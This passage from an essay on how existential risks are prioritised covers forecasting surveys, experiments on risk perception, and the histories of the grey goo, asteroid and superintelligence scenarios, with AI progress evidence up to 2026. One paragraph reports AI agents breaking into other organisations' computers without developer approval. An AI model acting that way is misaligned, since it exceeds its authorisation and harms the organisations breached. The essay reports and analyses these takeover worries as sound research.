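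The estimates are also old. Participants last changed them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2025 reports analyse those forecasts and include no new ones, so they cannot show whether either group now rates the risk from AI further above that from nuclear war.

### Counting war as a risk factor

All these surveys attribute each disaster to whatever directly kills people. This understates dangers that mainly make other disasters more likely, which Ord calls risk factors. A war between great powers, for example, might not kill everyone, but it could lead governments to build biological weapons or to deploy AI systems before anyone had checked that they were safe.

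Suppose that the chance of existential catastrophe this century would be 15% if great-power war were impossible. Suppose also that the possibility of war raises the risk from everything else to 17%, close to Ord's total. This could happen if there were a 20% chance of war, and if the other risks came to 25% in a century with a great-power war and 15% in one without:

0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 25% = 17%

If war also has a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe directly, the combined risk is about 17.1%. War's total contribution is therefore about two percentage points (17.1% − 15%), or about twenty times its direct risk.

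An imaginary hazard with a 1% chance of directly causing an existential catastrophe, and no other effects, would be ten times as important as war by direct risk but only half as important by total contribution. Counting indirect harm can therefore move war above some hazards, but war would still rank below AI and engineered pandemics if Ord's direct estimates for them were correct.

The figures of 15% and 17% are illustrations, but people worried about AI do seem to believe in such an effect. In the discussions between the two extreme groups, a war between major powers lasting at least a year was one of the events that would most change the worried group's estimates. Karger suggests in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris that this group expected such a war to speed up investment in AI, as the Second World War led to the Manhattan Project. He adds that more powerful AI might increase biological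 risks.

Contributions measured in this way overlap. If a war causes governments to rush out a dangerous AI system, preventing either the war or the system would prevent the disaster, so the disaster counts towards both. The contributions of all the hazards can therefore add up to more than the total risk. AI may also be a risk factor, for example if it makes nuclear war more likely, so researchers would have to recalculate its contribution too before comparing it with war's.

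The same calculation works for climate change. If warming raised the risk from everything else by only 0.2 percentage points, that increase would be twice the direct risk Ord gives warming. To measure the indirect effect, a survey would have to ask forecasters how likely an existential catastrophe would be with and without severe warming, instead of how likely warming is to kill everyone.

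## Experiments on why some risks hold attention

People use judgement both to estimate the chance of a disaster and to choose which one to study, and psychologists have spent about fifty years measuring how striking events can mislead it. The experiments give critics of existential-risk research less support than they might expect, because the best-known finding about dramatic dangers has mostly failed to replicate. Other findings suggest that people underrate disasters that have never happened, including a takeover by machines. Nearly all the participants were students or members of the public, so the results are weak evidence about researchers.

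### Judging causes of death

In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated the availability heuristic by asking people whether R is more often the first or the third letter of English words. Most people said the first. R is more often the third letter, but words are easier to recall by their first letter.

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues looked for similar errors in judgements about death. They gave 106 pairs of causes of death to 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group. Participants chose the more likely cause in each pair and estimated how many times more likely it was. Strokes killed 85% more Americans than accidents did, but 80% of the students thought accidents killed more, and on average the students judged accidents to be 25 times as common. The typical student's ratios were wrong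 by a factor of 22.5 and the typical League member's by a factor of 17.6.

Another 74 students estimated how many Americans died each year from 41 causes, after learning the true figure for one of them. They overestimated deaths from most rare causes and underestimated deaths from most common ones. They also gave higher figures for some causes than for others that were about equally common. One group estimated that tornadoes killed 688 people a year, when they killed about 90, and that diabetes killed 2,138, when it killed nearly 39,000.

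The participants estimated that homicide caused 8,441 deaths a year, less than half the true figure of 18,860. People often cite homicide as a cause that the participants overestimated, but their estimate was high only relative to those for other common causes, which were even further below the true figures.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers examined 184 days of a local newspaper. It reported 9.6 times as many deaths from homicide as from suicide, although suicide was more common, and never mentioned a death from diabetes. Students tended to give relatively high estimates for causes that appeared often in the newspaper, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.56 in the two groups. In a final experiment, the researchers explained these biases and asked participants to avoid them, but the participants could not.

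### A finding that mostly failed to replicate

Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded that people overestimate dramatic causes of death and underestimate undramatic ones, but they never tested the difference statistically. Pachur (2024) tested it in *The perception of dramatic risks*. He classified the causes as dramatic or undramatic based on the original researchers' remarks, and checked the labels by asking 250 Americans how dramatic they found each cause. He then compared the 1978 data with two later studies, of 45 people in Germany and 85 in Switzerland.

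Pachur ranked the 41 causes of death by actual deaths, by media coverage and by people's estimates. Relative to undramatic causes, dramatic ones ranked about ten places higher by media coverage than by actual deaths. They ranked only about one place higher by people's estimates, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

Pachur measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the same data. The 1978 results favoured a difference between dramatic and undramatic causes by about 8 to 1. The German and Swiss results each favoured no difference by nearly 5 to 1, and the three studies together favoured no difference by about 7 to 1. When he added eight sets of estimates from studies that had not measured media coverage, the evidence still leaned towards no difference but became inconclusive, so a small effect remains possible.

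The participants' estimates followed the deaths they knew about among friends and acquaintances, and were little related to media coverage once Pachur controlled for the true frequencies. He suggests that people remember sensational news stories but give them less weight when judging what is common.

This is less reassuring for existential risks, because nobody knows someone who died in a nuclear winter or an attack by a superintelligence, so people cannot use their own experience to correct the impression they get from the media. Pachur also accepts that news coverage may affect how worried people are, even if it does not change their estimates of how many people die. Worry could influence a researcher's choice of subject as much as an estimate does.

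### Dread and unfamiliarity

In a 1987 article in *Science*, Paul Slovic, one of the researchers on the 1978 study, reviewed studies in which participants rated many hazards on qualities such as how new they were and whether people could control them. Two factors, dread and unfamiliarity, explained most of the variation in the ratings. Participants dreaded hazards that seemed uncontrollable and could kill many people at once. Unfamiliar hazards were new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. The more participants dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it, while unfamiliarity mattered less.

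Hostile AI and grey goo should score highly on both of Slovic's factors, dread and unfamiliarity. Nuclear war should also cause great dread, but it is more familiar. Climate change is unfamiliar in Slovic's sense because it is slow and hard to observe, but gradual warming probably causes less dread than a nuclear explosion.

Dread is sometimes reasonable, since a hazard's power to kill many people at once is a good reason to study it. Dread distorts priorities only when people react to something irrelevant, such as a frightening image, or count the same feature twice. Slovic's ratings mix relevant and irrelevant qualities, so they cannot measure how much of the extra concern is mistaken.

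### Disasters that nobody remembers

The availability heuristic can also cause the opposite of the error that critics suspect. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's 2008 book, Yudkowsky argues that people probably underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it.

His main evidence comes from floods. Many people refuse flood insurance even when governments subsidise it heavily. Geographers found that managers on flood plains seemed to treat the worst recent flood as the largest one worth worrying about. Dams can make this worse by preventing the regular small floods. People then feel safe and take fewer precautions, and the floods that do occur are so much more destructive that average yearly damage rises.

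The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener makes a similar argument in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016). He argues that people neglect a danger when no example comes to mind, which he calls the "unavailability heuristic". He also points to "mass numbing", the failure of concern to grow with the number of victims, and "underdeterrence", the weak effect of penalties that somebody would have to enforce after the catastrophe. Experts usually worry less than the public about memorable dangers, but Wiener thinks they worry more than the public about rare catastrophes.

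If Yudkowsky and Wiener are right, we should expect people to give superintelligence too little attention, and the researchers who study it are correcting a public mistake. But a field that attracted unusually anxious people would also be more worried than the public, so we can't tell which group is right from the difference between them. The flood studies are also only indirect evidence, because people on a flood plain can misjudge the risk by extrapolating from small floods they have seen, while nobody has seen a small version of human extinction.

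People can also overlook climate change because examples of its harm don't come easily to mind. Sunstein (2005) connected the availability heuristic with climate change in *The Availability Heuristic, Intuitive Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Climate Change*. In 2006 the psychologist Elke Weber gave a fuller account of why global warming does not frighten people. She argued that strong emotions make people act, but statistics about distant harm rarely produce such emotions. Personal experience seldom helps, because people who learn about risks from experience tend to give too little weight to rare events unless one has just happened.

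If a type of flood has a 1% chance of happening each year, someone who lives in the area for 30 years has a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of never seeing one. Most residents would then have no memory of such a flood, even if warming had recently made it more likely. Slow change adds the problem that Kuhlemann calls creeping normalcy.

Lack of experience should therefore lead people to worry too little about both hostile AI and severe warming. This could explain why the public neglects existential risk as a whole, but not why researchers would focus on one of these hazards more than the other.

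Enthusiasm for technology might make researchers underestimate the risk from AI. Yudkowsky describes experiments by Melissa Finucane and colleagues on the affect heuristic, in which people judge particular facts by a general good or bad feeling. People who were given favourable information about a technology's benefits also judged it less risky, though the information did not cover its risks. Yudkowsky recalls making this mistake himself when he expected AI to bring greater benefits than any other technology and felt no anxiety about it. This research suggests that the hopes of early transhumanist researchers would at first have made the danger from AI look smaller, whereas critics cite the transhumanist background of many early researchers as a source of excessive attention to AI.

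### Films and detailed scenarios

The worry behind Bostrom's good-story bias is that fiction can supply the examples that history lacks. Yudkowsky calls a similar error "generalization from fictional evidence". He writes that journalists who mention the *Terminator* films in articles about AI treat the plot like a historical case that might happen again, though they don't claim it is true.

He supports this with experiments on anchoring, the tendency to keep an estimate too close to a number one has just seen. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked participants whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or below the number it showed, then asked for an exact estimate. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, although participants knew the number was random.

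A two-hour film could plausibly have a larger effect than a random number, but Yudkowsky cites no experiment in which watching a film about AI changed anyone's estimate of the danger. Pachur's participants seemed to recognise that the news was a poor guide to how people die, and they may be just as able to discount a film.

There is more direct evidence on the effect of detail. Two events can never be more likely together than either is alone, or in symbols:

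p(A and B) ≤ p(A)

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, 88 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had campaigned on social issues. 89% of them thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. The longer statement fit her description better, so these students overlooked that every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

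People make the error even when they can win money by avoiding it. In another experiment, 125 students could win $25 if a sequence they chose came up when the experimenters rolled a die with four green faces and two red ones. About 65% chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it must be less likely, but its extra green makes it look more typical of a mostly green die.

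Professional forecasters made the same kind of mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of them how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland, and gave significantly higher figures. The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine.

Detailed accounts of extinction could have the same effect. Suppose that a story about superintelligence depends on seven steps, and that each has a 90% chance of happening if the earlier ones do. The whole story then has a 48% chance of happening (0.9⁷), but a reader who finds every step convincing may think it much more likely. A step-by-step account of how a border dispute leads to a nuclear war, or how a drought leads to the collapse of civilisation, could also mislead readers in this way.

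Yudkowsky points out that people tend to make the opposite error, guessing too low, when they estimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen. If seven independent disasters each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 52%. Because humanity could die out in many different ways, readers may overrate each detailed scenario and still underrate the total risk. Detail can also make reassurance too convincing. An argument that a technology is safe because it has five safeguards can seem stronger than it is if it depends on all five working.

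Detail may also affect which kinds of protection people want. Yudkowsky describes a study in which business students said how much they would pay for terrorism insurance on a trip to Bangkok. The average offer was higher when the policy covered less: $17.19 among students asked about the flight home, $13.90 among those asked about both flights, and $7.44 among those asked about the whole trip. If researchers or funders had a similar preference, they would favour defences against one vivid hazard over work to reduce the general vulnerabilities that Liu and colleagues emphasise.

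### Predictions for four hazards

The table applies these findings to four hazards. The predictions are inferences, because most of the experiments concerned much more ordinary events.

| Mechanism | Grey goo | Hostile AI | Nuclear war | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of real events | Too little concern | Too little concern about a takeover | Concern because of Hiroshima, but too little about a larger war | Concern after floods and heatwaves, but too little about slow or extreme warming |
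| Good stories | Too much concern | Too much concern about sudden takeovers | Too much concern about wars with a dramatic plot | Too little concern, except about sudden disasters |
| Dread and unfamiliarity | High concern | High concern | High concern, mainly from dread | Lower concern |
| Conjunction fallacy | Too much belief in a detailed account | Too much belief in a detailed account | Too much belief in a detailed path to war | Too much belief in a detailed path to collapse, with little effect on estimates of warming itself |

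For hostile AI, the first two mechanisms have opposite effects. People who look for past examples will find none, but those who think of films will find many. No experiment has measured which effect is stronger, so neither critics nor defenders can say whether ordinary psychology exaggerates the danger or hides it.

These mechanisms also poorly explain which risks the field studies. Existential-risk researchers publish a good deal on climate change but little on grey goo or nuclear war, which should both attract great interest if good stories or dread guided researchers' choices.

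### How people compare extinction with near-extinction

People who agree about probabilities may still disagree about how bad each outcome would be, partly because of scope neglect, the failure to value a larger harm in proportion to its size. In an experiment that Yudkowsky describes, three groups said how much extra tax they would pay to stop birds drowning in oil ponds. The groups offered averages of $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People were slightly more sensitive to scale when human lives were at stake. In a study of drinking water, they would pay only four times as much to prevent 600 times as many deaths.

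In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied whether people find extinction uniquely bad, meaning that they judge the step from near-extinction to extinction to be a greater loss than the step from no disaster to near-extinction. Their 2,507 participants came from the British public, the American public and British universities.

In a world of eight billion people, a disaster that killed 80% of them would kill 6.4 billion, and extinction would kill 1.6 billion more. For someone who counts only deaths, the step from that disaster to extinction therefore adds less harm than the disaster itself. For someone who also counts the generations that could have followed the survivors, it adds more.

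In experiments by Schubert and colleagues, participants thought that humanity should prevent its extinction, but they did not generally find it uniquely bad. More of them found extinction uniquely bad when the question was about an animal species. Participants also found human extinction uniquely bad when it meant losing a utopian future. The researchers conclude that people focus on the immediate death and suffering and think less about the long-term consequences.

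These results suggest that the field and the public disagree partly about values. A person who counts immediate deaths will find a nuclear war that kills most of humanity almost as bad as a superintelligence that kills everyone, while an existential-risk researcher who counts future generations will find the superintelligence far worse, even if dramatic stories don't sway them. The result for a utopian future also fits Cremer and Kemp's complaint that hopes of a technological paradise shape the field's priorities, though it does not explain a preference for AI over other causes of extinction.

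### Whether researchers share these biases

Studies of other professionals give mixed evidence on whether expertise protects people from these errors. In research that Slovic reviewed, students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. A small group of risk specialists ranked it twentieth, and their rankings closely followed estimated annual deaths. Specialists in existential risk have no annual death toll to follow, so they may lack this advantage.

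Yudkowsky also describes a study of financial analysts. For stocks they knew well, the analysts expected riskier investments to bring higher returns, as economic theory predicts. For unfamiliar stocks, they seemed to rely on a general good or bad feeling, and expected the ones they felt good about to be both safer and more profitable. Superintelligence and nanotechnology are more like the unfamiliar stocks, because information about them is scarce.

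Knowledge can make some biases worse. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge gave students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. Students who knew more about politics were more biased towards what they already believed, apparently because they could think of more objections to the other side. An expert on AI or climate change might defend a favourite subject in the same way.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether vividness affects existential-risk researchers themselves. Jehn and colleagues note that there has been little meta-research of any kind on the field, and *Attitudes towards Existential Risk*, Effective Thesis' guide for students choosing a research topic, says that relatively little work directly addresses how people reason about such risks. Recent work, such as *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman,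 Caviola and colleagues, 2026), still concentrates on the public. The 2022 forecasting tournament included experts, but its organisers did not vary how vividly they described each hazard, so the experts' higher estimates could reflect either knowledge or bias.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Experimenters could give researchers the same technical facts about a hazard, give a random half of them a detailed story as well, and then ask both groups how likely a catastrophe was and how they would divide a research budget. If the story raised the estimates or the budget for AI but not for climate change, critics would have much better evidence than they have now. Many existential-risk researchers know the literature on biases and might guess the experiment's purpose, though a warning about bias did not help participants in the 1978 study avoid it.

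## Three dramatic scenarios over time: grey goo, asteroids and superintelligence

Nobody has tested whether vivid stories sway existential-risk researchers, but the history of particular scenarios offers an indirect check. If researchers follow the evidence, their interest in a scenario should rise and fall with the technical case for it, whereas drama would keep them worrying after the case had weakened. Grey goo, asteroid impacts and superintelligence are all dramatic, and the evidence on each has changed greatly since people first raised the alarm. The case for grey goo weakened, and specialists began to drop it years before public alarm peaked. Astronomers found that a large asteroid impact this century is very unlikely. The evidence that AI could be dangerous grew stronger, though much of the argument about superintelligence remains unsettled.

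### Grey goo and the arithmetic of doubling

Grey goo began as a warning in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a mostly hopeful book by the American engineer K. Eric Drexler. Drexler imagined "assemblers", machines far smaller than a living cell that would build objects by putting atoms in place. A system of assemblers could also copy itself if it had instructions, energy and raw materials.

Drexler estimated that such a replicator would need fewer than 150 million atoms, and assumed a billion to be cautious. Placing a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If every copy also copies itself, the number of replicators after *t* seconds is:

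N(t) = 2^(t/1000)

Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, which allows 36 doublings at one every 1,000 seconds, and 2³⁶ is about 69 billion. If only the original machine could make copies, it would produce 36 in the same time.

The next table extends the calculation. It assumes that the atoms are all carbon, so that each replicator weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms.

| Time | Doublings | Replicators | Total mass |
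|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | About 1.4 milligrams |
| 18 hours | 66 | 7 × 10¹⁹ | About 1.5 tonnes |
| 29 hours | 105 | 4 × 10³¹ | About 800 billion tonnes, more than all the carbon in living things |
| 38 hours | 138 | 3 × 10⁴¹ | More than the Earth |

The last row is impossible, and Drexler noted that the bottle of chemicals in his example would be empty long before then. He also pointed out that bacteria double about as fast in good conditions. They have not consumed the planet, because they run out of food and other organisms eat them. The arithmetic shows how fast a replicator would multiply if nothing limited it, but not whether anyone could build one able to live on whatever it found outdoors.

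Later in the book, Drexler suggested that tough artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything might outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He wrote that people who worked on nanotechnology already called this the "gray goo problem".

In the same chapter he warned of two other dangers, though only the runaway replicators had a memorable name. Advanced AI systems might gain enough knowledge and power to displace humanity, and governments could use replicators and AI to make weapons, watch their citizens and do without workers. He thought the novelty of machines acting on their own should not distract readers from the more traditional danger from governments.

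### Bill Joy's alarm

The scenario reached a wider audience when Wired (2000) published an essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy quoted Drexler's passage on grey goo at length and added that the disaster could start with "a simple laboratory accident".

Joy had first read the book in the 1980s and felt good about nanotechnology afterwards. Physicists then convinced him that it might not work, or at least not soon. He changed his mind in 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that engineers could now make electronic components out of single molecules. Joy reread Drexler, found he had forgotten most of the section on dangers, and decided the dangers were greater than Drexler had thought. He considered the breakthrough that would make assemblers possible "quite likely within the next 20 years".

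Joy was responding to a technical development, so he can't have been only reacting to a dramatic story. But the development was only loosely relevant, because a molecule that works as a switch is very far from a machine that can find food, extract energy from it and build a copy of itself. By 2020 nobody had built an assembler of the kind he expected.

### How the scenario lost support

In 2000, Robert Freitas, who studied medical uses of nanotechnology, worked out some of the physical limits in a paper on the website of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded. He gave the scenario a more formal name, "global ecophagy", meaning the eating of the world's ecosystems. The main limit was heat, because taking living matter apart and rebuilding it as machinery would release so much energy that fast replicators would noticeably warm the planet. Freitas calculated that replicators slow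 enough to add only about 4°C would take about 20 months to finish.

Twenty months is about 500 times as long as the 29 hours in the table. Freitas thought watchful authorities would notice such a process in time to stop it. His calculation rules out a disaster that is both very fast and hard to detect, but it doesn't rule out disaster altogether, since the extra time would help only if somebody had a defence that worked.

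British scientists took up the question after Prince Charles expressed concern about nanotechnology. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reported that many participants at its workshop with the Royal Academy of Engineering thought self-replicating "nanorobots" were probably physically impossible. Some experts there were more concerned that nanotubes and other tiny particles might harm people's health in unpredictable ways. In their full report of July 2004, the two academies said self-replicating machines were too far in the future to concern regulators. That summer, Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* called visions of grey goo "probably wide of the mark".

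Drexler had by then turned against the scenario. In June 2004, he and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that a factory does not need free-living replicators. Machines fixed in place, each making one part and passing it on, would be simpler and more efficient. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) compared such a factory to a desktop printer. It could not move around or feed itself, and nobody trying to make useful products would have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator requires.

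The participants in the British workshop and Drexler reached a similar practical conclusion for different reasons. Many of the participants thought the machines impossible, while Drexler maintained that no physical law forbids them but that a safer factory would be more efficient. His argument is stronger against accidents than against sabotage, because somebody who wanted to destroy the biosphere would not care about efficiency. A saboteur would still have to solve the engineering problems, probably without industry's help.

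### Drexler's regret about the name

Drexler did not regret mentioning the danger. In 1986 he had feared that the promised benefits of nanotechnology, such as cures for cancer, would lead people to ignore its risks. But he wished he had chosen a less "appealingly alliterative" term than "grey goo". He thought the scenario would have drawn less attention if he had called it "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication".

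This comes close to the comparison needed to test the effect of vividness, in which the same facts are presented in a duller form. But it is one person's guess about what would have happened, and Drexler had an interest in the answer. He believed that fear of grey goo had led other scientists to deny that his kind of manufacturing was possible, and that this had held back the research he favoured.

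The dates are better evidence. According to Drexler, researchers in molecular manufacturing had begun to discard small self-replicating systems by the early 1990s, more than ten years before he wrote. Joy's essay appeared in 2000 and the British inquiry followed in 2003, so public concern grew after engineers had found a better design and much of the technical reason for the scenario had gone. However, the people who sustained that concern were mainly journalists, novelists and their readers, along with a distinguished computer scientist from another specialism.

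Existential-risk researchers responded somewhat differently, focusing more on nanotechnology weapons than on grey goo. Participants in the 2008 Oxford survey already thought such weapons were much more dangerous than nanotechnology accidents. Sandberg (2014), in *The five biggest threats to human existence*, set grey goo aside because it is hard to make a machine replicate and there are easier ways to cause destruction, but he still ranked nanotechnology fourth. He argued that if governments could print weapons cheaply, an arms race might move so fast that each side would be tempted to strike first. In an online discussion summarised the same month in Gizmodo's *What Most Freaks Out Scholars Who Study The Future Of Humanity?*, he again named arms races and "smart poisons" as the danger instead of grey goo.

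*Engines of Creation* had covered military uses and surveillance from the start, so it would not be quite fair to suspect Sandberg of replacing one frightening story with another to keep nanotechnology on the list. But both dangers depend on a method of manufacturing that nobody had developed, and Sandberg admitted that he could not judge how likely they were. Existential-risk researchers now publish little about nanotechnology of any kind, though their interest in it fell more slowly than the case for grey goo weakened.

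### Finding the large asteroids

Sandberg left asteroids off his list because one was very unlikely to wipe out humanity. He could be fairly confident of this because astronomers had spent years looking for them.

Few scientists treated asteroid or comet impacts as a serious threat to humanity before 1980, when Luis and Walter Alvarez and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid had ended the age of the dinosaurs. An impact is still the leading explanation, although huge volcanic eruptions in India happened at about the same time. In July 1994 astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter, and in 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across within ten years. It had found that many by 2011.

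Astronomers have now tracked about 95% of these objects, according to *Extinction of the human species*, which cites an estimate by Ord that one of them has a 1 in 120,000 chance of hitting the Earth this century. The effect of the search on this figure is easy to work out. If no tracked asteroid is on course to hit, only the untracked 5% can contribute to the risk:

remaining risk = risk before the search × (1 − share tracked)

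The risk before the search must then have been 20 times as high, or about 1 in 6,000 per century. The estimated risk fell because astronomers learned that nearly all the large asteroids were already on safe paths, not because they moved any.

An impact by an object just over a kilometre wide would probably not cause human extinction either. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs was about ten kilometres across, and some scholars think that groups of people would survive even one of that size.

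As the danger from large asteroids receded, governments turned to smaller ones. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020, but NASA had found fewer than half by the deadline. Finding these smaller objects does less to prevent extinction, though it may still help prevent a global catastrophe. Baum has proposed treating impacts by objects at least 100 metres across as potentially catastrophic worldwide, because nobody knows how well modern civilisation would withstand them.

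### The deflection test and a false alarm

On 26 September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. Neither asteroid threatened the Earth. Dimorphos took 11 hours and 55 minutes to orbit the larger asteroid before the collision, and about 32 minutes less afterwards. NASA had set a change of 73 seconds as its minimum for success.

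Deflection works best with long warning. If engineers changed an asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second, and gravity had no further effect, after 20 years the asteroid would be about 6,300 kilometres from where it would otherwise have been. That is roughly the Earth's radius, enough to turn a direct hit into a graze or a miss. With one year's warning, the push would have to be 20 times as strong to move the asteroid as far. One successful test leaves some doubt about whether deflection would work on other asteroids, which may be much larger or have a different structure.

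Good data can quickly change how dangerous an asteroid appears. Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024 and estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres across. NASA calculated a small chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. The estimate rose to about 3% in mid-February 2025, the highest NASA had recorded for an object of that size, then fell almost to zero within a week.

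Such a rise and fall is normal. Early observations leave a wide range of places where the asteroid might be on the date of the possible impact. If the range is 800,000 kilometres long and every point in it is equally likely, the Earth takes up about 1.6% of it. New observations might halve the range while leaving the Earth inside, which would double the chance of an impact to 3.2%. Further observations usually narrow the range until the Earth falls outside it, and the chance drops to zero. News coverage of 2024 YR4 grew as the probability rose, but astronomers had sound reasons for each figure they published, and the alarm ended when the data improved.

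Governments may therefore fund work on asteroids partly because the risk is easy to measure and act on. NASA can state what share of the objects it has found, and a deflection test either moves the target or fails. Work on few other hazards produces such clear results. By contrast, the MacArthur Foundation stopped funding nuclear work after its consultants saw no clear path to the programme's goals.

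Drama could still have helped. Two Hollywood films about impacts, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, came out in 1998, the year NASA adopted its first search target. The science had been accumulating since 1980, so the films are unlikely to have been the main cause. But because asteroids are both vivid and measurable, we can't use their history to separate the two influences. Existential-risk researchers had the same films, yet wrote very little about asteroids.

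### Superintelligence as it looked in 2014

Sandberg's 2014 list is also a useful record of the case for worrying about AI before most of the present evidence existed. He put superintelligence third, behind nuclear war and engineered pandemics. For nuclear war he had at least a rough estimate of the risk, about 1 in 200 a year. He counted one crisis as serious as the Cuban missile crisis in 69 years and gave such a crisis a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war.

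He had only general reasoning about superintelligence. A small advantage in problem-solving had given humans power over the other apes, whose survival now depends on human decisions. A machine with a much larger advantage might pursue its goals very effectively, so badly chosen goals could lead to disaster, and people find it hard to state exactly what they value. Software could improve faster than a brain, since engineers can copy it or run it on faster computers. A program good at writing better programs might set off an "intelligence explosion".

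Sandberg did not know whether such an explosion was possible. He called superintelligence the danger on his list "most likely to either be massive or just a mirage". In the discussion that Gizmodo covered, he placed AI and nanotechnology further in the future than biological threats. His colleague Andrew Snyder-Beattie thought the world invested too little in reducing existential risks of every kind, and that this was worse for AI because many people did not take the danger seriously at all.

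In 2014, the AI and grey goo scenarios both involved a machine nobody had built and rapid growth nobody had observed. A sceptic had good reason to put them in the same category.

### What researchers have observed by 2026

Researchers can now measure the progress of AI systems. METR, an organisation that tests these systems, records how long tasks take skilled people and then finds the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this "time horizon" at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is a 61-fold increase, or one doubling about every five months. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent systems by up to 20%, but a change of that size barely affects the doubling time.

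In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. Unlike Drexler's doubling replicators, this trend comes from tests of working systems. Drexler's bottle is still a good reason to be cautious about extending the trend, because exponential growth stops when something runs out, and AI could run out of computing power, data, electricity or money.

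AI companies have also set thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest on its scale. It had first treated a model as "High" about seven months earlier. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) that Mythos 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. The companies are judging their own products, and a reputation for powerful technology can be good for business. But a high rating also has a drawback for the company, since OpenAI restricted access to Astra's full cyber abilities.

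In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that some of their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had broken into other organisations' computers. The incidents make one part of Sandberg's argument more concrete, because capable software did things its developers had not approved. They are much weaker evidence that an AI system would try to take power from humanity, or could keep it.

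In September 2026 more than 20 researchers published a paper on how fast AI might advance. They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The magazine *Exame* reported their view that, on some tentative extrapolations, AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. If those projects included AI research, this would be a step towards the intelligence explosion that Sandberg could not assess. The forecast is better supported than the arguments of 2014, but it depends on the trend continuing for nearly two more years.

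### The sceptics' case

Some sceptics about superintelligence doubt that present methods will lead to machines far more capable than people. Others accept that machines may become very capable but doubt that the result would be a catastrophe. The recent evidence affects these two doubts differently.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, belongs to the first group. In a September 2026 interview with the French magazine *Alliancy*, he called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Toby Ord, who gave AI the highest risk estimate in *The Precipice*, expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027, according to an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his work.

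Tests may also exaggerate what the systems can do in ordinary work. A test usually needs a clear goal and a reliable way to score the answer, and research projects often have neither. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original researchers rejected both sets of results. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technologist Ramez Naam argued that OpenAI's newer models had made little progress on the company's real research tasks.

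Two projects are a very small sample, and a system that could not do something in July may be able to do it a year later. Sceptics have often named an ability that AI lacked shortly before a new model acquired it. Even so, the results give reason to doubt that a 16-hour time horizon translates directly into 16 hours of a scientist's work.

The second group's case has weakened less. Sandberg's argument required a machine with bad goals, a large advantage over everyone else and no effective opposition. Longer time horizons are evidence about ability, which is only one of these conditions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that institutions take decades to adopt powerful inventions and that ordinary precautions can limit the harm in the meantime. A system may write excellent software and still depend on people for electricity, equipment and permission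 to act.

Specialists disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. *Extinction of the human species* quotes a 2023 open letter, signed by many leading technologists, that called on governments to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. The paper also notes that many research leaders consider this outcome highly unlikely.

Superintelligence differs from grey goo in the commercial incentives to build it. As Drexler argued, manufacturers had no use for a replicator that could live in the wild, so the dangerous design was also an inferior product. AI companies, however, have commercial reasons to build systems that act on their own for long periods, because customers will pay for work that nobody has to supervise. Whatever the chance that such a system would cause a catastrophe, people are already spending heavily to develop the abilities the scenario depends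 on.

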